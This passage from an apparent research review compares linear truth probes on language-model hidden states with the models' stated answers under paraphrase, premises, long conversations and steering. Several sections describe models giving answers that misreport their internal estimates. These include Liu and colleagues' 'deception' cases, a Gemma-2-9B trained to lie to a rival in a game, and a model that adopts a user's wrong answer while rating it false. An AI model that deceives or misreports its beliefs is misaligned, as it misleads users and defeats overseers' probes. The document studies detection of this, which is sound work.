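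Changing the wording of questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but individual answers changed far more. Factual answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 got 52.3% of the TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording and 52.7% by majority vote over all the wordings. However, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade on 16% of the questions, and 31% of the questions received more than one grade. Across all models and datasets, these figures reached 23% and 47%.

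AUC can hide changes in the same way, so the steady averages for probes shouldn't be compared with the flip rates for answers. That comparison would make almost any probe look more consistent than the answers.

Faghih and colleagues also found that models often got a question right in at least one wording. They suggest that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably, in which case a model could have a settled estimate even when its answer is wrong. But every additional wording gives a model another chance to be right by luck, so success on at least one wording overstates what it knows. Their explanation would have better support if a fixed probe on the hidden states gave the right verdict for the wordings that the model answered wrongly.

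Only a few cases show what happens inside a model when a paraphrase makes its answer wrong. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to earlier layers to see which word ranks highest at each one. For a question whose answer is "Greek", that word came to rank highest in the later layers with the original wording, but two paraphrases shifted those layers towards "film" and "English". This would be consistent with a middle-layer probe being steadier than the answer, but the output weights are designed for the last layer and can miss what earlier layers contain.

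### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have counted how often a fixed truth probe and the model's answers change their verdicts on the same paraphrases.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) provide the closest count of changed verdicts for both probes and answers, having tested 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They took the true statements each readout had accepted and measured the share it rejected after a change. The median rate was below 8% for probes in every condition, but often above 50% for answers.

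The answers and the probes were tested with different changes, so the huge advantage those figures suggest for hidden states doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison. To test the answers, Dies and colleagues put 100 statements about fictional or invented things before the question. To test the probes, they relabelled such statements as true in the training data and trained a new probe. The model read nothing new, so the hidden states of the test statements were identical before and after. The low rate shows that relabelling one group of examples barely moves a probe's boundary near ordinary true statements, but it can't show that the model's own estimate would stay stable if the model read something different.

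A direct test would train a probe on one wording of some facts and use the same examples to set thresholds for both the probe and P(True). It would then give both readouts several checked paraphrases of other facts and count how often each one's verdict changes. As with negation, the facts that a readout gets wrong would be the most informative.

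## Adding a premise: whether probes respond to context more coherently

A typo or a translation should not change whether a statement is judged true, but a new sentence before the statement sometimes should. For example, "In New York, days are shortest in December" is true. If the text first says that December is not winter in New York, a reader who accepts this should start to doubt the statement about the days, while a reader who knows it is false can ignore it. Random letters before the statement should not change either reader's judgment.

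*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) turns these expectations into error scores and applies them to truth probes and to the models' output probabilities. Probes trained on statements without context were usually more accurate than the output, but irrelevant text affected both about equally. Training the probes with context roughly halved their error from irrelevant text, although much of the improvement may come from the training.

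### Premises, hypotheses and four errors

The hypothesis is the statement to be judged, and the premise is the sentence before it. In these tests, each premise either supports or contradicts its hypothesis. The prompt asserts or denies a premise by calling it "correct" or "incorrect", as in "The statement 'December is during the winter for New York' is incorrect."

The prompt also calls the hypothesis "correct" in one version and "incorrect" in another, and the probe scores the hidden state at the full stop that ends each version. Schouten and colleagues combine the two scores with the same average that CCS uses, so the probabilities of a hypothesis and its denial always add up to one. The same is true of the language model's output, which they measure as the probability of "correct" relative to "incorrect". The tests therefore measure only how a verdict responds to the premise.

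Let p(h) be the probability of the hypothesis on its own. The premise effect is the change that an asserted premise makes:

PE = p(h; premise asserted) − p(h)

All four errors are multiples of this effect:

random-text error = |p(h; random letters) − p(h)| / |PE|

unrelated-text error = |p(h; unrelated sentence) − p(h)| / |PE|

ignored-denial error = max(0, [p(h; premise denied) − p(h)] / PE)

followed-denial error = |p(h; premise denied) − p(h; premise asserted)| / |PE|

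The first two errors should be zero, because neither random letters nor an unrelated sentence bears on the hypothesis. The other two correspond to incompatible ways of treating a denied premise. If a model accepts what the text says, denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more likely, and the ignored-denial error penalises any such increase. If the model instead relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, it should make no difference whether the text calls the premise correct or incorrect, and the followed-denial error penalises any difference. On any item these two errors add up to at least 1, so no readout can avoid both.

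These invented probabilities for the New York hypothesis show how the scores work:

| Text before the hypothesis | Probability | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | | |
| "December is during the winter for New York" is correct | 0.90 | +0.30 | |
| Random letters | 0.75 | +0.15 | random text 0.5 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.54 | −0.06 | unrelated text 0.2 |
| "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect | 0.69 | +0.09 | ignored denial 0.3, followed denial 0.7 |

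If the denied premise had lowered the probability to 0.30, the ignored-denial error would be 0 and the followed-denial error would be 2. If it had raised the probability to 0.90, as the asserted premise did, the ignored-denial error would be 1 and the followed-denial error would be 0. Either response could be coherent, depending on whether the model relies on the text or on its own beliefs. The actual readout, 0.69, is a mix of the two responses.

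### Accuracy and errors in Llama-2-7B

Schouten and colleagues used EntailmentBank, which has school science questions whose answers a model may already know, and SNLI, which has descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given. In SNLI, the premise is therefore the main source of information, although the wording of a hypothesis gives some clue to its label.

They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed an asserted premise. This table gives the results for Llama-2-7B at the layer where each probe was most accurate. Accuracy is for hypotheses that follow an asserted premise.

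| Dataset and readout | Accuracy | Random text | Unrelated text | Ignored denial | Followed denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EntailmentBank** | | | | | |
| Output | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Logistic, trained without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Mass-mean, trained without premises | 89% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic, trained with premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
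| Mass-mean, trained with premises | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| **SNLI** | | | | | |
| Output | 62% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Logistic, trained without premises | 85% | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Mass-mean, trained without premises | 88% | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Logistic, trained with premises | 95% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Mass-mean, trained with premises | 94% | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

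An error of 1 for random text means that the text changes the verdict as much as a real premise does. The output and most of the probes trained without premises have errors close to 1. The mass-mean probe does somewhat better on EntailmentBank, but on SNLI both of these probes react more to unrelated sentences than the output does.

The probes' large lead in accuracy on SNLI is probably not due to a badly placed threshold, because the output's average probabilities, 0.57 for supported hypotheses and 0.43 for contradicted ones, were already symmetrical around 0.5. But the lead almost disappeared in Llama-2-13B, where the output was right 87% of the time and the probes trained without premises were right 87% and 89% of the time. On EntailmentBank, errors on random text were higher in the larger model, at 1.38 for the output, 1.80 for the logistic probe and 1.48 for the mass-mean probe. So neither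 using a larger model nor using a probe reliably reduced these errors.

The EntailmentBank results may overstate the errors for unrelated text, because the unrelated premises are distractors that the dataset's makers ranked as possibly relevant. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one distractor is that clouds and dust block visible light, which could reasonably affect the answer. SNLI is a cleaner test because the prompt identifies the unrelated sentence as a description of a different picture.

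Denied premises gave the strangest result. The logistic probe trained without premises gave supported SNLI hypotheses an average score of 0.67 after an asserted premise and 0.75 after a denied one. According to this probe, telling the model that a description of four children playing in water is incorrect made it more likely that the children were wet. A denied description may be wrong only about the number of children, so it could sensibly lend the hypothesis some support, but that can't explain why a denial would support it more than an assertion does.

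### Whether the model or the training deserves the credit

The lower errors of the probes trained with premises may not be evidence of more coherent hidden states, because the errors are ratios and training with premises increases the denominator. Suppose random letters move a probe by 0.10. If a real premise also moves it by 0.10, the error is 1. If training doubles the effect of the real premise to 0.20, the error falls to 0.5, even though random letters still move the probe by 0.10.

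After an asserted premise, the mass-mean probe trained without premises gave supported SNLI hypotheses an average of 0.61 and contradicted ones 0.38, a gap of 0.23. When the probe was trained with premises, the gap was 0.83. Its error only halved, so if the premise effect grew anywhere near as much as this gap, the probe's reaction to random letters must have grown too. Training with premises seems to have made the probe better at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant text, but not at ignoring irrelevant text.

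The training labels are another reason for caution. In the examples with premises, a hypothesis was labeled true exactly when the premise supported it. A probe could therefore learn whether the hypothesis fits the text above it, much as a probe trained on plain statements can learn whether a city and a country match. The scores on denied premises fit this explanation. The logistic probe trained with premises gave supported SNLI hypotheses an average of 0.93 after an asserted premise and 0.77 after a denied one, compared with about 0.5 for hypotheses on their own. Under the error definitions, a small difference between assertion and denial suggests that the model relies on its prior belief about the premise. But SNLI premises describe pictures the model wasn't shown, so it has no basis for such a belief. The probe more likely detects that the premise and hypothesis describe things that go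 together, such as wet children and playing in water.

The probes that never saw a premise in training provide better evidence about the model. They still gave higher scores to supported hypotheses than to contradicted ones, and on SNLI they were right at least 85% of the time. Nothing in their training rewarded a response to premises, so the model itself must carry information from the premise into the hidden states of the hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues also looked for layers where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premise, and there seemed to be none, so the model doesn't appear to keep a separate record of what it would have judged without the context.

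Post-training may affect how a model treats denials. In the later layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct, the probes' verdicts depended much more on whether the text asserted or denied the premise than they did in the base model. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model to take earlier assertions as true.

The directions their probes found with and without premises also differed. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured such a difference as an angle in four newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a claim, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the hidden state for the false response from that for the true response. The vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles in early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that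 contradicted what a model had learned changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

These angles, however, measure how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim. Reversing a claim's label reverses both vectors, so the angle between them is the same whichever response is true. The angles therefore don't establish that the model's representation of truth changed. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the angles and changes in the models' output probabilities.

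### Moving the premise and watching the hypothesis

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether Llama-2-13B uses the truth direction, Schouten and colleagues shifted some of the premise's hidden states backwards along it while the model processed the text, as if the premise were less true. They made this change in layers 8 to 14, at "correct" and the following full stop. They did not directly change the hypothesis's states, and measured its probability with a probe for the same direction.

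Supported hypotheses became less likely and contradicted ones more likely. The largest change was about ten percentage points, for supported hypotheses. For comparison, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premise lowered the probability of supported hypotheses by 26 to 28 points on average, as measured by the mass-mean probes trained with premises.

Because the movements were opposite, the shift can't simply have carried over from one sentence to the next. The model must have combined the position of the premise with the relation between the two sentences. A shift along the logistic probe's direction had a smaller effect than one of the same length along the mass-mean direction, even though the logistic probe was usually the more accurate classifier. Marks and Tegmark found the same when they tried to change a model's output.

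Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief-like representation be used in producing the output, and this experiment meets only part of that requirement. It shows that the model uses the premise's position along the truth direction when it represents the hypothesis. But it measures the effect in the hypothesis's hidden states rather than in the output, so it doesn't show that the answer would have changed.

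In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why the truth of one sentence would affect how a model represents the truth of the next. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Telling true statements from false ones helps predict what comes next in such data, and the model developed a linear separation between them. If large models learn in a similar way, a true sentence is informative even when it is unrelated, because it suggests that the text is reliable. Some of the errors with unrelated text might then be reasonable guesses about the reliability of the source.

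### The same change made to a probe and to a prompt

Schouten and colleagues changed the text the model read. Dies and colleagues did this only when testing the model's answers, by adding statements about fictional or invented things to the prompt. When testing the probes, which seemed much steadier than the answers, they instead relabelled such statements as true in the probes' training data.

Their results by type of statement show what the answers were responding to. These are the median shares of accepted true statements that the models rejected after reading 100 others:

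| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, resembling real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, resembling fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within it | 17% | 29% |

The prompts contained the same number of statements in each case, so the amount of added text can't explain the differences. Dies and colleagues attribute them to familiarity, since a model has probably read about Bikini Bottom but not about a city called Norminsk.

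The way they counted rejections also contributes to the high rates. The model could answer that a statement was true, false, or neither, and both "false" and "neither" counted as giving up a belief. A model could reasonably answer "neither" more often after reading 100 statements about places that don't exist. The retraction rate treats a switch from "true" to "neither" the same as a switch from "true" to "false", even though the first is a milder change.

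Retraining put much less pressure on the probe to change its classifications. In the test on cities, the probe's training data still contained roughly 1,500 real statements labelled as true, along with the relabelled ones, whereas the prompt contained no such statements.

### A fixed direction over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to general yes/no questions. They then kept the probe fixed and lengthened the context by inserting conversations before new questions. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, and they summed these differences to get the factuality margin. A negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers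 higher overall.

A short prompt reversed the first version of the probe, so that it scored false answers to science questions above true ones. In the prompt, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model's turns contained two absurd answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that the probe might be tracking appropriate answers rather than true ones, so they trained a new one that included opposite-day examples with their factual labels. Any consistency the new probe shows on opposite day is therefore a result of that training.

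The new probe could still fail on conversations that its training hadn't covered. In one of them a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the powers of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues presented them as if it had. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern:

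| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

So the probe was no steadier than the model's answers. Both stayed the same on unrelated facts and reversed on the topic under discussion. The probe was less steady in one case, when Lampinen and colleagues added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier statements about chakras. The probe's margin for general facts shrank, although the model still answered about 95% of those questions correctly. The margin for questions about chakras partly recovered but didn't become positive.

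A reversal need not be incoherent. If a model treats the earlier conversation as a premise, answers that fit the conversation should become more probable. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe this as playing a role. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. We would not expect that if the model had made a lasting change in what it took to be true. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun that was clearly presented as science fiction.

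The evidence covers only a few conversations, and the correct answers about consciousness are disputable, because the scoring counts a denial of conscious experience as factual. The questions about chakras were meant to be less ambiguous. The reversals also appeared in Gemma's 12B model but not clearly in the 4B one, so the larger model was again no more stable. CCS probes did even worse. Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 runs out of 100 that had classified general questions well without a conversation, but after a long conversation these probes often fell below chance even on general questions.

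The correct verdict may still be present in the hidden states when a fixed probe reverses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a case in which a model follows instructions about which answer to give. If every training example comes from one such context, the truth determines the prescribed answer, so the training data can't distinguish a probe that detects the truth from one that detects the prescribed answer. A probe trained on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model, so the truth was still linearly readable there. However, that probe had more training examples, including labelled ones from the context where the first probe failed, and the study leaves a comparison with equal amounts of data to future work. Some of the probe's consistency across contexts therefore comes from being trained on labels from both.

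## What disagreement between probe and answer shows about belief

When a probe disagrees with a model's answer, the answer may misrepresent what the model takes to be true. But the probe may also be wrong, or both may be little better than guesses. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorts such disagreements by the confidence of the probe and of the answer.

They tested two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They counted the option with the higher probability as the model's answer. For each dataset, they trained a separate probe, a logistic regression on the last layer's final hidden state after the model had processed a question and a possible answer.

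Liu and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether Sting is a police officer. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the probe gives "no" a probability of only 0.55, they call the case confabulation, meaning that the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. If the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.95, they call it "deception", in quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends to mislead. In both cases the probe is scored as correct. Liu and colleagues use a third term, heterogeneity, for disagreements that arise because the probe does better on some questions and the model's answer does better on others.

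| Questions and model | Accuracy of the answer | Accuracy of the probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was always more accurate, but on BoolQ and SciQ the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident contradictions were rare on both datasets, so most disagreements had an unsure probe, an unsure answer or both. One reason is that the probes were well calibrated, meaning that verdicts they gave with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Because a calibrated probe's average confidence equals its accuracy, GPT-J's probe, which was right on 62.5% of BoolQ questions, could have been at least 95%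 confident on no more than about 28% of them. The answers were much less well calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK, and were often overconfident.

Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. The models' answers on CREAK were about as accurate as guessing, possibly because the threshold was badly placed. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and think a better one would substantially change the disagreements, especially on CREAK.

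Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the probe's and the answer's probabilities, choosing the weight on separate questions. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, by up to 1.9 points, so the answer must have contained some information about the truth that the probe had missed. Part of the probe's lead came from being trained on labelled examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

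### Correct answers that a model never writes

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case that models contain more knowledge than their outputs show. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 short-answer questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. A readout's knowledge of a fact is the share of pairs in which it scores the correct answer higher. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a readout of its hidden states does better on this measure than any readout of its output probabilities.

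A linear probe beat all three output scores in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. P(True) was always the best output score, and the probe's average lead over it was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The lead ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

These are some of the scores that Gemma gave when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name is also that of a BMW engine:

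| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, while P(True) ranks five correctly and the probability of writing the answer ranks three. The probe's ranking counts as perfect knowledge of this fact under Gekhman and colleagues' definition. But all its scores are below 0.5. If we treat 0.5 as the cutoff for true, the probe labels both correct answers false, while P(True) labels them true, along with BMW and BMW Group. A good ranking shows that the hidden states help to tell the answers apart, but it doesn't show that the model believes one of them is true.

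In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, from 21.2% for the models' default answers to 23.7%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised it to 22.3%.

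A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in ranking, because the definition only compares answers to the same question. Training might explain some of it, since the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and P(True) from none. Another reason for caution comes from Villuri and colleagues, who tested the usual set-up, in which probes judge answers that a model has generated. They found that ten surface features of the answer text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. Gekhman and colleagues also used one wording per question and left out related facts, so their result doesn't show whether the hidden knowledge is consistent.

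### Four explanations and four criteria

A gap between probe and answer could mean at least four things. The probe may show what the model believes while the answer misreports it. The answer may show the belief while the probe picks up information the model doesn't use. The model may have several belief-like states, with different ones affecting the probe and the answer. Or it may have no settled belief and form a new judgment each time someone asks. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use help choose between these explanations, though each is a matter of degree.

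Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The requirement applies only to claims whose truth we know and that the model ought to know too. This leaves out many questions on which we would most like to know a model's view, such as whether humans have free will.

A probe can also be accurate without reading beliefs specific to one model. Ashuach and colleagues could predict which questions a model answered correctly about as well from another model's hidden states as from its own, but the models they compared were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions. Where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own hidden states did about 5% better on factual questions but no better in mathematics. Evidence that distinguishes a model's own beliefs from what similar models know has to come from the minority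 of questions on which the models differ.

Coherent verdicts should be consistent under negation and rewording, and should also extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". We can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities given to "even" and "odd" should still add up to one.

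But coherence alone is not enough to show that a probe tracks what the model believes. We could label every statement by whether it would be true in a world exactly like ours except that Bokaro is in China. Those labels would never contradict each other or change with the wording. A probe that matched them would be perfectly coherent and almost perfectly accurate, without showing what the model believes. Coherence is even weaker evidence if the probe's training rewarded it, as in CCS.

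Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If true statements about cities lie on one side of a probe's boundary and true statements about animals lie on the other, a probe trained on cities can't show what the model believes about animals. Herrmann and Levinstein count the different directions for plain and negated city statements as weak evidence against uniformity. They call the requirement pragmatic because a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way we can't easily read. Liu and colleagues used a separate probe for each dataset, so those probes don't test uniformity.

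The use criterion requires the representation to affect what the model does in the way a belief would. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper on a rainy day. If we edit its hidden states to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, its advice should get worse. The criterion doesn't require truthful answers, because a liar also relies on true beliefs. Disagreement between probe and answer is therefore compatible with belief, as long as what the probe reads still influences the answer.

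### Changing the hidden states to change the answer

Marks and Tegmark tested use by moving hidden states along a probe's direction. The prompt contained two translations of Spanish words labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third statement, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states at its last word and full stop, scaled so that the shift would turn an average false statement into an average true one according to the probe. They then measured how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE moved:

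effect = (after the shift − false statements) / (true statements − false statements)

An effect of 100% means that, after the shift, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. If false statements normally score −0.6 and true ones 0.6, a shift that raises the false ones to 0.3 has an effect of 0.9/1.2, or 75%.

| Probe trained on | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
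|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 13% | 55% |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 77% | 58% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic | 33% | 61% |
| Cities, plain and negated | CCS | 31% | 55% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mass-mean | 85% | 81% |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 5% | 18% |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 70% | 68% |

Intervening along a direction learned from sentences about cities changed the model's verdicts on Spanish words. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe found, at least for simple facts and direct questions about truth, and some evidence that it uses it the same way across topics. But probes of about equal accuracy differed greatly in their effects, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much the model relies on its direction.

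The last row makes the results harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark had trained that probe to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. It classified true and false statements poorly in general, yet its direction moved the answers almost as far as some truth directions did. Likely translations are nearly always the true ones (a correlation of 0.95), so in this test moving a statement towards "likely" resembles moving it towards "true". The effects of the two kinds of direction differed more when the shift went from true to false. In the 70B model, the mass-mean direction from plain and negated cities moved true statements 95% of the way to FALSE, compared with 27% for the direction from likely text. Negated translations would better distinguish truth from likelihood, because there the likelier text is usually false.

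Labelling a statement TRUE or FALSE is also a narrow kind of use. By the standard of the umbrella example, the same edit should also change advice or decisions that depend on the statement.

### Better estimates than the model acts on

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied decisions in games where something important was hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. The players were three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. In four of five cases, linear probes trained on the correct values estimated the hidden quantity more accurately than the models' stated estimates did. The fifth case, guessing a secret word, used a readout that was not a trained probe.

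In one set of games, the model repeatedly chose between two moves against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Playing the best move according to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the hidden states towards a different estimate. This moved the model's choices closer to those it makes when that estimate is true, but only in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%.

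The models seem not to have used the information the probe found, but they also failed to act on the estimates they stated themselves. When Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot but did not reliably improve. The models used openly stated information badly too, so their poor play is not a sign that the information was hidden.

The probe's estimates also became less coherent as the games went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays a certain move 80% of the time and another type 40%. Each time the model sees that move, the odds that it faces the first type should double. In the early rounds, the probe's estimates followed this rule more closely than the model's stated estimates did. By round 10, the correlation between the changes in the probe's estimates and the correct changes had fallen below half its initial value. The probe's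 estimates were more accurate and at first more coherent than the answers, but they met the use criterion only weakly. Sobotka and colleagues call these estimates beliefs in the game theory sense, and note that philosophers may mean something else by the word.

A model can use information in its hidden states even when shifting those states barely changes its answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for telling it to an ally and giving a rival the other number. A trained version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. It must have used the true number to do so, because otherwise it would sometimes have told the rival the truth by accident. Yet moving the hidden states along a direction that ranked the true numbers perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

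### A probe for the truth or for the prescribed answer

In the same game, a probe can appear to reveal a belief when it has learned something else. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally can't separate the true number from the prescribed answer, because the two are always the same. With the rival they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to one. On the model that always lied, this probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in the final layer, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

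Someone who took this for a truth probe would find that it agreed with the lies. That agreement wouldn't show that the model had come to believe them or had stopped representing the truth, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true number perfectly.

Testing a probe on more examples from the same context doesn't help. For one set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. One probe came from conversations under those instructions and the other from conversations under different ones. On the same set of conversations with the rival, their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986, so one usually indicated that the model took the lie to be true and the other that it didn't. Similarly, in the base version of Apertus, two probes trained on correct labels ranked negated statements in opposite orders. To claim that the probe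 shows the belief and the answer misreports it, we need a reason to trust one probe over the other that doesn't rely on already knowing the truth.

The use criterion doesn't settle the matter here, because the direction that tracks truth best may not have the most influence on the model's answers. In a version of Gemma-2-9B prompted to lie, the direction from mixed conversations was accurate in both contexts, but it had less effect than the ally-only direction, which was accurate in only one. When the number was 1, shifts along the mixed direction varied how often the model told the rival the truth from 37% to 52%, while shifts along the ally-only direction varied it from 16% to 93%.

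The perfect probe may also only be detecting a copy of the input, because the prompt states the number. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached perfect accuracy in later layers, which suggests that the model had computed the number. But none of the models reliably lied to the rival in that version.

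### Four signals in one conversation

If a model had one belief about its answer, different measures of its confidence ought to move together. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this by asking short factual questions and then sending a follow-up message. Each message asked again, agreed with the model, or said that it was wrong and offered a particular answer. Tran trained a probe on the first round to tell right answers from wrong ones, and kept it fixed for the second. The other measures were the confidence the model stated, the probability of the words in its answer, and P(True). These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions:

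| Follow-up | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Offers a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Offers the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Asking again gives the model no new information about the fact, so a measure of belief should hardly change. P(True) hardly changed, but the probe's score rose by 0.32 on the 81 questions the model got wrong both times, even when Tran used probes trained without those questions. The score also rose when the model adopted the right answer. Tran therefore describes the probe as following the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

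After the follow-ups that offered a wrong answer, the probe's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while that of P(True) stayed at about 0.86, so the model's own output was the steadier readout in this test. The result held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and to some extent for Llama-3-8B, but not for four other models. Tran makes no claim about what the models believe.

The model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one 30 times. In those cases P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so it averaged at most 0.15 afterwards. The model was repeating the user's answer while rating it as probably false. This is better evidence that an answer misreports a belief than most comparisons with probes, because the answer and P(True) both come from the model's output and neither used labelled examples.

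Tran argues that measures which respond to different messages can't all estimate one underlying confidence. That is true if each measure depends only on that confidence, but measures can respond to other things as well. Qwen's stated confidence fell as the conversation got longer even when its accuracy stayed the same, which looks like an effect of length and not a second belief. To show that there are several belief-like states, researchers would have to find that each is coherent and that the model uses each for something.

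*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that one direction in the hidden states separates falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't, and that this direction is almost at right angles to the truth direction. The model can thus represent what a character would accept separately from what is true. Whether a representation of what the character would accept is a belief depends on whether we attribute beliefs to the character as well as to the model.

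### One number behind many answers

Inferring a belief from many answers, as Smolin and Wilder did, avoids the problem of choosing a probe. They assumed that the inferred number for each case, z, lies between 0 and 1 and affects every yes/no decision in the same simple way:

logit P(yes) = α + β·logit(z), with β above zero

Here logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)). Each framing of the question has its own α and β, so the threshold can differ between framings, but a higher z must make "yes" more likely in every framing.

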